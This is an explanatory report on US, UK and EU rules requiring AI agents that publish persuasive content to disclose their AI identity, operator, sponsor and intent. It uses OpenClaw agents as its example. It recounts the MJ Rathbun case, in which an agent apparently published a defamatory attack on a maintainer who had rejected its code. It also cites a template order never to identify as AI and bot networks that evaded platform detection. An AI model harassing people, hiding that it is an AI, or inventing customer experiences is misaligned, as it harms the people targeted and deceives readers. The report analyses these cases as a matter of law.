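# Disclosure and authenticity obligations for AI agents that publish persuasive content

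## What is an AI agent that publishes persuasive content, and what could it have to disclose?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts so that it can plan and act with little human direction. A model alone, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, only returns text to the user. With a login and a way to post, it can publish product reviews, forum comments, personal stories and political arguments, often before any person has read them.

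Much of this content is persuasive, meaning it is meant to change what readers believe, buy or vote for. Someone reading a positive review would want to know whether a customer wrote it and whether the seller paid for it. Endorsement law covers part of that, and newer laws on bots and AI-generated text cover another part. When an agent writes the review instead of a human, these questions are about several parties rather than one person, and the reader cannot see most of those parties.

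### How a publishing agent works

OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents that became popular in early 2026, is a convenient example because its makers publish the manual and some of its agents have left long public records of their activity. People install it on their own computers and talk to it through ordinary chat apps. Earlier agent software required programming skill, but with OpenClaw, according to the United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could run an agent.

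An AI agent usually relies on a separate model for its reasoning. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) explains that an OpenClaw agent typically sends its messages and files to an outside company's model, such as Claude or GPT, and acts on the response. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent systems, found that nearly all of them depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

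The model retains nothing between sessions, so the agent's character must be stored in text files. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an explainer from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, describes these files. SOUL.md holds the agent's personality, values and manner of speaking. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, such as safety rules and when to speak or keep quiet. MEMORY.md holds notes the agent has saved for later. The model reads the files when the agent starts up and adopts the character they describe. A few lines of plain English are therefore enough to create a persona, which is the name, biography and voice under which an account posts. The agent can also edit the files, so its persona may come to differ from the one its owner wrote.

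A scheduler then starts the agent. OpenClaw's *Automation* page describes jobs that run the agent at fixed times or in response to outside events, without a person prompting it. Standing orders, which are permanent written permissions for a type of work, determine what the agent may do when it runs. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* page gives a sample for social media in which the agent reviews audience figures on Monday, drafts posts from Tuesday to Thursday, and sends the owner a summary on Friday. The sample says that "All posts require owner review for first 30 days, then standing approval," so from day 31 the agent can publish posts the owner hasn't read. It also includes the rule "Never identify as AI in public-facing content."

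That is a template in a manual, and nobody has counted how many people have copied it. Still, an owner who pastes it in ends up with an agent that conceals that it is AI, perhaps without having thought much about it. Most of the systems in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* also do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

To publish, the agent also needs credentials, which the owner can supply or the agent can obtain. When the Bau Lab's agents needed email, they installed and configured a mail program and began sending messages without being told how. The lab writes that after a week, a typical agent has an email account, a browser and a social media presence. The agent can then post with one command or a few clicks in an automated browser.

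When the agent next wakes up, it collects mentions, comments and audience figures and passes them to the model, then replies or changes its approach. On Moltbook, a discussion site for agents only that opened in January 2026, agents return by default about every four hours to browse, post and comment. This step matters a good deal for persuasion because an agent can answer objections, which a leaflet cannot do, and it doesn't get tired of answering them as a human campaigner does.

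### Who stands behind a post

At least five parties are involved in an agent's post. The model developer trains and serves the language model. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. The sponsor is the party whose product, cause or candidate the content promotes. A shop that runs its own agent is both sponsor and operator, while a brand that hires a marketing firm is only the sponsor. The platform hosts the account, and the reader sees the post. The developer of the agent software could be a sixth party, but OpenClaw's developer has little control after the download because the program runs and keeps its data on the owner's machine, without a central server.

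The developer, platform, sponsor and operator each know different things about an agent. The developer processes the text that the agent sends to the model, but may not know what name the answer will be published under. The platform knows the account and its sign-up details, which may be unreliable. The sponsor knows that it paid, but perhaps not how the firm it hired does the work. Only the operator can know nearly everything, and operators are easy to overlook when only their agents are visible. Within 72 hours of its launch, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) recounts that researchers at the security company Wiz then traced them to about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. The count of registered agents was itself unreliable, since one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds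 of thousands of accounts.

### Four things an agent could disclose

An AI-identity disclosure states that an AI wrote the content or runs the account. An operator disclosure names whoever runs the agent. A sponsorship disclosure names whoever pays for the content or benefits from it. An intent disclosure states that the system is trying to persuade people, and what it is trying to persuade them of. People often call all of these "transparency", but any of them can appear without the others.

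Suppose a headphone maker pays a marketing firm, and the firm runs an agent that chats about headphones on a hobby forum under the name Dana. If Dana's profile says "I am an AI", readers know that Dana isn't human, but they may think a hobbyist runs it for fun. If the profile instead gives the marketing firm's name and address, readers know where to complain, but they may still assume that an employee writes the posts and that the firm has no client. "Paid for by", followed by the manufacturer's name, discloses who is paying, but readers could still take Dana for a person with a sponsorship deal. "I'm here to get you to buy these headphones" discloses the aim, but readers could still take Dana for an unpaid enthusiast.

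Real disclosures are usually partial. Toji, in *I Built a 10-Agent AI Team on My MacBook*, an article on a site for programmers, ends by identifying itself as an AI agent running on OpenClaw and adding that "the human (David)" approved the text for publication. This disclosure is better than most because it covers AI authorship, the operator's first name, and human review before publication. It includes nothing about sponsorship or aims. There may well be nothing to disclose, but readers can't tell from the omission whether the article has no sponsor or a hidden one.

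Intent is the hardest of the four to determine. Payment leaves a contract or an invoice, and an operator is a specific person or company. But an agent's aim may have been set in a file that the agent later rewrote, or may have formed during an argument with a stranger. An operator's honest description of that aim could therefore be wrong within a month.

### Authenticity and accuracy

Disclosure mainly concerns authenticity, which is whether the persona and its experiences are what they seem. Accuracy is a separate matter of whether the claims are true. For example, an agent might post as a mother of two just back from a week at a seaside hotel, and give the correct price, pool hours and walking time to the beach, all taken from the hotel's website. Every statement a fact-checker could look up is correct, but the children and the stay are invented. If a real guest misremembered the price,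 her review would be authentic but inaccurate.

People who investigate political manipulation already use this distinction. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing the actors' "true identity or intentions". A campaign made up entirely of true statements could meet that definition. The operation it describes built a research institute's website out of copied and misattributed academic work. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, points out that the operation also listed real experts who had never agreed to appear. The institute's claim to the scholarship was false, though the scholarship itself may have been sound.

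An AI label can therefore stop readers from mistaking an agent for a person, but it doesn't prevent the agent from publishing falsehoods. In February 2026, an agent that everybody recognised as an agent apparently published falsehoods about a named person.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. He told the story in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reprints the first post in full. Coding agents had been sending projects like his many poor contributions, and matplotlib had adopted a rule that a human who understands the code must take responsibility for each change. An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. He later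 explained that he had written up the task for beginners to learn on, which took him longer than making the fix himself would have.

The agent's log of the next two hours, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), shows a small version of the publishing pipeline. The agent queried GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, for Shambaugh's record of contributions. It found that he had made similar performance changes, including one with a 25% speedup, while the agent claimed 36% for its own. It wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy, published it on its website with a few typed commands, and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The link was broken, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. The first item on its list of next steps was to "monitor if Scott responds or doubles down."

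The post was about 1,100 words long and attributed the rejection to ego, prejudice and fear of competition. According to Shambaugh, it presented invented details as fact and used personal information gathered from around the web. Its complaint about the code was also weak, because the maintainers concluded after further discussion that the speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having.

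Some readers still believed the agent's attack. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog and less often where people had read his account or the original thread. This is his own impression and isn't based on a sample, but the pattern is plausible. It suggests that labelling content as AI-written may not stop readers from believing it, because the attack was open about coming from an AI and its whole complaint was that matplotlib did not welcome AI agents.

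The operator eventually came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the account in his fourth post. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. Its instructions were to schedule its own reminders for checking mentions, proposing code and answering comments, and to blog often. The operator supervised it only through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" once the complaints arrived.

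The agent's SOUL.md came with the account. It opens by describing the agent as "a scientific programming God!" Later lines instruct the agent not to "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and to champion free speech. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file forbids being an asshole and leaking private material, and declares everything else "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. It contains nothing like the elaborate tricks people use to bypass a model's safety training.

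Rathbun's file has no instruction to ask before acting externally, and that omission may matter as much as what the file contains. Copies of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* from later in 2026 include the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally", and a subsequent version tells the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. The template may not have included this caution in February. If it did, either the operator or the agent could have removed it. The operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech were added.

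Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack with no instruction or approval | 75% | Research and long posts too fast for a person; 59 hours of continuous activity; an apology post and no further attacks |
| The operator directed or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous and unverifiable, could message the agent at any time, and stayed silent for days |
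| A human wrote it and posed as an AI | 5% | No earlier attack of this type; an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity |

These are the cautious personal estimates of Shambaugh, the man the agent attacked. The firmest evidence is the activity record, in which he found that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. That makes the last explanation hard to believe. It is much weaker evidence against the second, because the record would look the same if the operator had sent a single message in the eighth hour. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) had made a similar point at the time, writing that the episode looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but that it was also trivial to prompt one into doing it.

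Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people suppose, since easy and untraceable harassment is now possible either way. He is probably right as far as the public is concerned, but the answer matters a lot for deciding what the operator did wrong. As one reader objected under his second post, a deliberate abuser can always plead malfunction if nobody can tell the difference. Settling the question would require the operator's logs and messages, and someone would have to identify the operator to get them.

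The agent ran for six more days after the attack, sending code to other projects and blogging about it, and the operator never explained why. Shambaugh could appeal only to whoever might be reading. Asking the agent didn't help either. In one comment it wrote that it had been deployed by "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the name of its own account. An agent can disclose who operates it only if the operator has made their real name available to it.

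Accounts differ somewhat on how visible the AI was. *No One to Blame* (2026), a scholarly analysis of unaccountable AI, describes a "human-passing" identity spread over GitHub, a blog and X, with a self-description as "a scientific coding specialist". A commenter on Shambaugh's blog traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. Someone glancing at a code request might well have taken the account for a person. But the account also identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, Shambaugh knew what it was when he closed the request, and anyone who read the attack found out in the opening lines. The AI-identity disclosure was imperfect, but it reached the people who needed it. The log also contained an intent disclosure of a sort, under the heading "Counterattack".

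Shambaugh called for rules on AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. He also asked the agent's operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The operator came forward but stayed anonymous, and the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1373*, lists the deployer as unknown.

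## What do endorsement and fake-review rules require of an AI agent?

MJ Rathbun had nothing to sell, so consumer law had little bearing on its attack on Scott Shambaugh. But in the United States, two texts from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, apply to agents that promote products. The Endorsement Guides explain when praise for a product is deceptive. The Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials bans fake reviews and allows courts to fine the businesses responsible. Neither contains a general duty to disclose that an AI wrote something. However, both treat a made-up experience with a product as deceptive, and an AI agent has no real experience with most of the products people buy.

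### What counts as an endorsement

Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), an endorsement is any promotional message for a product that consumers are likely to take for the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser is the party whose experience the message seems to reflect, which "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution." An endorser therefore doesn't have to exist, and it doesn't help an advertiser to point out that its endorser is invented. If a headphone maker's agent promotes the headphones on a forum as Dana, an invented hobbyist, Dana is an endorser because forum members are likely to take the posts for a real person's opinion.

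When an agent speaks openly for a brand, its statements may not count as endorsements. The Guides give the example of a television announcer, known to viewers only as a drug company's spokesperson, who praises a pain remedy. This is not an endorsement, because the announcer speaks in the company's place and claims no personal experience. An account in a shop's own name that posts "Our new headphones run for 40 hours" is much like that announcer, though the shop still needs evidence for the 40-hour claim.

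The Guides define "product" to include services, brands, companies and industries. The definition doesn't mention candidates or ballot measures, so the Guides don't address an agent's political arguments.

An endorser's connection to the seller must be disclosed if it could affect how much weight people give the endorsement and a significant minority of the audience doesn't know about or expect it. The FTC counts payment, jobs, family ties, free products and even the chance of a prize as connections. In an example close to Dana's case, a robot manufacturer's employee promotes its new product on a discussion board without mentioning the job. The employee should disclose the job, and the manufacturer should train its staff and monitor posts that it ordered or has reason to know about. An agent that the manufacturer runs is at least as closely connected to the manufacturer as that employee is.

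The disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", which means hard to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. On social media it must be unavoidable. A disclosure on the account's profile page fails because people who see the post could easily miss it, and one behind a "more" link also fails. The disclosure also must not conflict with anything else in the message. An agent would thus have to disclose in every promotional post, not just in Dana's biography. In answers to businesses' questions about the fake-review rule, FTC staff treat a disclosure in the first line of a written review as unavoidable.

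Advertisers, endorsers and intermediaries can each be liable. Advertisers are responsible for misleading or unsupported claims in an endorsement and for undisclosed connections to the endorser, sometimes even when the endorser is not liable. Endorsers can be liable for claims they should know are deceptive, including a false claim to have used the product. Advertising agencies, review brokers and similar firms can be liable for creating or spreading endorsements they should know are deceptive. Software can't pay a judgment, so if the endorser is an AI agent, the FTC would have to pursue the operator or the sponsor.

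The sponsor can't avoid liability by showing that the agent improvised. In another of the FTC's examples, a skin care company asks an influencer to review a lotion, and she claims on her own initiative that it cures eczema. The company is liable if it can't substantiate that claim, even though it never suggested it. A company can reduce this risk by instructing its endorsers, monitoring them and getting false posts taken down, but this is "not a safe harbor". An owner who adopts the sample standing order in OpenClaw's manual and stops reviewing posts after 30 days gives up much of that protection.

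### The fake-review rule and its fines

The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and they carry no fines of their own. To act against a seller who ignores them, the FTC has to show a breach of the Act itself. The Rule is binding law and carries civil penalties. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), which reprints the Rule in full, cites a 2017 case in which the agency acted under section 5 against trampoline sellers who ran supposedly independent review sites. Anyone who did the same today would also risk civil penalties.

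The FTC began work on the Rule in November 2022 with a notice about, among other things, reviews "by people who do not exist", as it recounts in the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The Rule took effect on October 21, 2024. Its central provision forbids a business to write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents any of these:

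- that the reviewer exists
- that the reviewer used or otherwise had experience with the product
- what that experience was

The Rule's ban covers both consumer reviews and testimonials. A consumer review is an evaluation posted on a site that collects them, such as a retailer's product page. A testimonial is an advertising message that readers are likely to take for a customer's experience, and it can appear anywhere. An agent that posts a five-star rating on a shopping site has written a review, and one that praises the product in a forum thread on the seller's behalf has probably written a testimonial.

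FTC staff explain that this provision concerns what happened when someone used the product, and that merely misrepresenting an opinion of it falls outside. For example, "I slept eight hours" is a claim about experience, while "I like the packaging" is an opinion. The distinction gives an agent less room than it may seem to, because a persona that offers only opinions can still misrepresent that a reviewer exists.

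Whether a business must have known that a review was false depends on what it did. The provision has no knowledge condition for writing, creating or selling a fake review. A business that buys reviews or spreads testimonials about its own products is liable only if it knew or should have known that they were false. FTC staff don't expect a business to investigate every review, but they do expect it to notice warning signs, such as reviews that appear too soon after purchase, an unusually large number of reviews in a short time, or reviews that refer to the wrong product. An agent that posts around the clock could easily produce all three. Staff also advise businesses not to supply the text of a testimonial without a reasonable basis for thinking it true of the person giving it. A seller who instructs an agent to write as a satisfied customer is unlikely to have one.

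Courts can impose civil penalties only for knowing violations, even where the ban itself does not require knowledge. The maximum is $53,088 per violation. Agencies normally raise such figures every year for inflation, but the White House Office of Management and Budget cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left it without the October 2025 price data (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). An agent could write a hundred convincing fake reviews in a morning, while a person might need weeks. If a court counted each review as a separate violation, the business could owe up to $5.3 million.

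The Rule also bans selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, likes, reposts and comments generated by bots or by accounts that belong to no real individual. The FTC had pursued sellers of fake followers, such as Devumi, before the Rule existed. The Rule's ban applies to "anyone", not only businesses, but the person must have known or had reason to know that the indicators were fake, and the indicators must be usable to misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. A group of agents that follow a brand and praise its posts could break this ban even if they write no reviews.

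### A supplement that cured an agent's insomnia

Suppose a supplement company hires a marketing firm, and the firm's AI agent publishes this unlabeled post on a health forum: "I hadn't slept properly for years. Two weeks of these capsules cured my insomnia."

In a nearly identical example in the Guides, a weight-loss company procures a fake review reading "I lost 50 pounds" and has it published on an independent site. The FTC considers this deceptive because no genuine user wrote the review and it doesn't reflect anybody's honest experience. The company would also need scientific evidence that its product can produce such a loss. The insomnia post has the same defects, and it also hides the connection to the company. Under the Rule, the marketing firm created a testimonial from a customer who doesn't exist. The company caused its dissemination, and would be liable if it knew or should have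 known that the story was false. If the company knew the firm used software, it could hardly claim to have believed the story, though it might argue that it didn't know.

Now suppose the firm adds "#ad" at the beginning. This tells readers that someone is paying, which may be enough to disclose the hidden connection, but they will still think a paid person took the capsules. In a similar example in the Guides, a manufacturer pays customers $20 each for positive reviews. Unlike the agent, these reviewers are real customers, but their reviews are deceptive even if the payment is disclosed, because the manufacturer paid specifically for praise.

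Replacing "#ad" with "I am an AI agent" discloses that a human didn't write the post, but it hides the company's role again. The post still claims two weeks of use and a cure, so it misrepresents experience with the product. Some readers might think the agent was retelling a real customer's story. The label also contradicts the text beneath it, and the Guides require a disclosure to be consistent with the rest of the message.

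Using both labels discloses who paid for the post and what wrote it, but the agent still never had insomnia or took a capsule. The claim that the capsules work also needs separate proof, because the FTC treats a consumer's endorsement as a claim that the product is effective and doesn't accept endorsements as scientific evidence. Labels may not correct the impression a vivid story leaves. When the FTC tested advertisements with prominent disclaimers such as "Results not typical", readers still took the experiences to be generally representative. Those tests were about typical results, not AI authorship, so they are only suggestive here.

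A notice admitting that the story is fiction would address the problem. The Guides don't treat an obviously fictional commercial, such as two shoppers chatting about detergent, as an endorsement. A forum post with the notice "This story is invented, and nobody took the capsules" might not count as one either, but few sellers would want to pay for such a post, and they would still have to prove that the capsules cure insomnia. It would be simpler for the agent to drop the first person and describe a sound clinical trial, if there is one, or to quote a real customer accurately and disclose any payment.

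Finally, suppose a hobbyist's agent makes up the post without the company asking for it, and the hobbyist earns nothing from it. The closest example in the Guides is a dog owner who buys a new food with their own money and praises it online. The owner has no connection to the manufacturer, so nobody can attribute the post to the manufacturer, and it isn't an endorsement. The Rule's ban on fake reviews applies to businesses, and FTC staff confirm that ordinary consumers can't be liable for what they write in reviews. So an entirely false story about a medical cure may violate neither the Guides nor the Rule.

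That exemption is easily lost. If the hobbyist's agent adds links that earn a commission on each sale, it has a material connection to the seller. If the company puts the story on its homepage, the story becomes an endorsement and the company becomes responsible for it. An honest AI label would then make the company's position worse, because the company would find it hard to explain why it featured a post that said "I am an AI agent" as a customer's experience.

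### Can an avatar have used a product?

The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, reached much the same conclusion in 2026. In *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, NAD attorney Protzmann (2026) writes that an "AI-generated" label is insufficient when the deception is a human endorsement that never happened. Even with a label, an artificial performer may not claim to be human or to speak from actual experience. She published this on the day a New York law began requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, partly to make the point that complying with such a law doesn't make a false testimonial true.

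In August an NAD vice president said that an avatar or virtual persona "by its very nature cannot have used a product", according to MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). A *New York Times* video report prompted the remark. It had found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans.

The NAD relies largely on voluntary compliance, and its view doesn't bind the FTC. FTC staff are somewhat more accommodating. They point out that the Rule has no blanket ban on AI avatars and that the Commission drafted it so that it wouldn't prohibit virtual influencers. An avatar's words may count as a testimonial, but the Rule forbids them only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. This could allow an avatar to read out what a real customer wrote. However, the Guides still treat a substitute face as deceptive if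 it misrepresents something important about the endorser, such as an older customer's skin.

The two positions are compatible as long as the NAD's sentence is about the avatar's own experience. That sentence is plainly right for capsules, mattresses and hotels, but less clearly right for software. A coding agent such as MJ Rathbun can time the programs it changes, and an agent that rents server space for a month could truthfully report how often the server failed. The Rule's phrase "used or otherwise had experience with" might cover such use, although the FTC surely had human customers in mind. An agent that reviews only what it has tested and states that it is software at least isn't inventing anything.

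### Warning letters and cases in 2025 and 2026

The FTC was slow to use the Rule. By late December 2025 it had alleged a violation in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case, Growth Cave, was mainly about false earnings claims, but it also involved testimonials from people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for the company. That month the FTC also sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. The letter template, dated December 22, has a blank for the alleged conduct, with sample text about employees paid for collecting five-star reviews from friends and family. In it, the FTC tells recipients to stop any violations at once and reply within five business days.

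Two larger cases followed in 2026. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service on May 11. They allege that the company posed as a local home repair business but employed no technicians, and they are seeking civil penalties under the Rule. Minnesota filed a similar suit.

The other case is the closest so far to one about an AI agent. TruHeight sold gummies and shakes that supposedly made children taller. The FTC's *Complaint* against the company and its two founders describes about 176 automated Facebook and Instagram profiles that looked like real users. A contractor ran them from 2023 and used ChatGPT to write their comments, some of which described the experiences of invented customers. One founder told the contractor to use "VPN's and different IP addresses" so that Facebook wouldn't notice.

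In the complaint's emails, the founder and the contractor appear to treat the bots as an ordinary marketing project. In October 2023 the founder complained that platforms had suspended almost 50 bots in a week and that people were recognising them. The contractor replied that 97 accounts still worked, about the proportion it had expected, and that only 15% of comments were being flagged. It blamed the remaining problems on ChatGPT, saying that good prompts could control the output only up to a point.

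These bots posted to order and had much less freedom than an OpenClaw agent. The FTC didn't need a new legal theory to charge the fake profiles. It used section 5, treating them as a false claim that the posts reflected real and unbiased users. The count for non-existent reviewers, brought under the Rule, instead concerns reviews that employees wrote for the company's own website. The FTC probably didn't apply the Rule to the bots because the emails about them are from 2023 and the Rule took effect a year later. The case shows that section 5 can deal with AI-written personas, but it doesn't test how the Rule applies to them.

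TruHeight settled, and the FTC announced a final order with a $4 million judgment. The FTC suspended all but $750,000 of it because the respondents couldn't pay. The order also bars them from misrepresenting that a reviewer exists or has used a product. Each violation of the order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, the maximum set in the FTC's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The complaint did not name the contractor who built and ran the bots as a respondent.

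### Rytr and the makers of writing tools

The company behind a writing tool is one step further from the reader than the contractor was, but the FTC tried to hold one such company liable in 2024, then reversed itself a year later. Rytr sold an AI writing service with a feature that drafted customer reviews. The agency charged it under section 5 in an enforcement sweep called Operation AI Comply, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. It argued that Rytr gave users the means to deceive consumers, and that selling a tool that produced detailed reviews without regard to accuracy was itself unfair. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. The company settled, and the order of December 16, 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

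Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from the Rytr order. By the end of 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and the White House had told the FTC to look for past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC withdrew the order on December 22, the same date as its warning letters about fake reviews.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which supplying others with the means to deceive has been unlawful: the supplier gives sellers marketing material that is already deceptive, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint against Rytr fitted none of these, because it didn't allege that Rytr knew of any deception or that anyone had published a review its tool had drafted. Such a tool also has honest uses, such as giving a real customer a first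 draft to edit. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the theory behind the complaint would equally condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

The pencil comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a pencil doesn't supply the details of a holiday that never happened. A tool that turns a few words into a specific, plausible customer story makes deception much easier. But the FTC's evidence did have a gap, because without a published review it couldn't point to a reader who had been deceived.

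The reversal makes the current FTC unlikely to pursue a general-purpose model developer over fake reviews written by someone else's agent. But it doesn't protect a supplier that knows what its customer is doing. TruHeight's contractor knew that its accounts were fake and that their comments described imaginary customers, and it promised to help the accounts avoid detection. No court has ruled on the Rytr theory, because the company agreed to both the order and its withdrawal. A future Commission could revive the theory in a case with stronger facts.

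### Britain and the European Union

British and EU law also prohibit invented customer experiences. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans submitting or commissioning a fake consumer review, defined as one that claims to be based on a person's genuine experience but isn't. The ban took effect in April 2025, and the competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, lists false consumer reviews and endorsements among the practices that are always unfair. The list also includes traders posing as consumers, so a seller's agent could break EU law by posing as a consumer, even if it never claimed to have used the product.

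Websites that display reviews have more legal duties in Europe than in America. The US Rule exempts businesses that merely host reviews, and FTC staff confirm that these businesses have no duty to check them. British law requires publishers of reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones off their sites. In the EU, a trader may not claim that its reviews come from real customers unless it has taken reasonable steps to verify this.

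*Kas atsako už reklamos pažadus, kai juos skelbia DI sukurtas žmogus?* ("Who is responsible for advertising promises made by an AI-created person?"), an article on the Lithuanian news site 15min, follows a media inquiry into whether a wellness group's advertisements had presented AI-created people as real. Under British and EU rules, the trader is normally responsible. But those rules apply to traders, so the hobbyist whose agent invents a cure for insomnia, for no reason and without payment, may fall outside them too.

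## What do bot and AI-labelling laws require?

Bot and labelling laws apply because a machine runs the account or wrote the text, whereas consumer law mostly applies to sellers. California passed an early one in 2018, and the European Union's began to apply in August 2026. These laws differ a good deal in which posts they cover, and most require an agent to disclose that it is an AI but not who is paying for it.

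### California's bot law

California's Business and Professions Code section 17941 makes it unlawful to use an undisclosed bot to deceive people in the state for certain purposes. Its chapter, sections 17940 to 17943, has been in force since July 2019.

A bot is an automated online account where all or substantially all of the posts or actions are not the result of a person. Legilist's *AB 410* (2025), a page on a later bill, reproduces the definition. An OpenClaw agent that posts on its own schedule easily fits it. Because the definition concerns the account and not the text, someone who generates fifty reviews with ChatGPT and pastes them in by hand isn't using a bot. Someone who shares an account with an agent and writes half the posts probably isn't either. The chapter defines "person" to include corporations, so a marketing firm could argue that its agent's posts are the result of a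 person, the firm itself. A court would probably reject that argument because it would exempt nearly every commercial bot.

A bot's operator breaks the law only if they intend to mislead people about its artificial identity and do so for the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". An operator could meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose an agent with a human name posts an accurate summary of a candidate's tax plan. Readers are misled about what wrote the summary, but arguably not about its content, so the operator may have done nothing unlawful. If the agent also claims to be a nurse with two children, some of the content is false too.

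Intent is also harder to prove with an agent than with the scripted bots of 2018, whose owners knew what they would post. An owner who writes an instruction to hide that the agent is an AI leaves good evidence of intent. An owner who pasted in OpenClaw's sample without reading it closely has a better defence, as does one whose agent later deleted a disclosure from its own files.

Finally, the deception must aim to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh had neither aim. The law may also not cover an agent that spreads invented stories about vaccine injuries. It may not cover one that campaigns for a bill in the state legislature either, because legislators' votes aren't votes in an election.

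Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the section. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. It doesn't have to name the operator or sponsor.

The chapter imposes no duties on platforms and specifies neither an enforcer nor a penalty. To enforce it, the state attorney general or a district attorney would probably have to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices and allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property. The law works reasonably well against fake customers but less well against fake voters, because a court may not consider a political campaign, let alone a lone partisan, to be engaged in a business practice.

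### The failed attempt to widen it

AB 410, a bill that Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced in February 2025, would have removed most of these limits. It would have extended disclosure to all bots, whatever their purpose, according to *AB 410* (2025), a hearing analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A bot would have had to identify itself before interacting with anyone, answer truthfully when asked, and not mislead people about what it was.

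The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) also counted accounts as bots if generative AI produced their posts, and it replaced "person" with "human being", which would have dealt with the argument about corporations. The committee proposed putting the duties on whoever uses the bot and adding an express means of enforcement. The amended bill provides for public enforcement and a penalty of $1,000 per violation. Both MJ Rathbun's operator and the hobbyist with the insomnia story would have had to comply.

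The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), and the Senate's judiciary committee then approved it 13 to 0. It stalled over money in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, whose *AB 410* (2025) warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts from additional lawsuits. The committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it keeps bills with large costs, and held it there on August 29, 2025. LegiScan listed no later action as of July 2026, and the two-year session has since ended, so the 2018 law still covers only sales and votes.

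### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It puts some duties on providers, which develop AI systems and bring them into use under their own name, and others on deployers, which use the systems under their own authority. An agent's operator is normally a deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably start from them.

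Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission's examples of such systems include social media bots and coding agents. Interaction means a two-way exchange, even if the AI starts it. The rule therefore covers an agent that answers comments, but may not cover one that posts once and never reads the replies.

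When a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the guidelines require the provider to build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. OpenClaw's sample standing order sets almost exactly the opposite rule.

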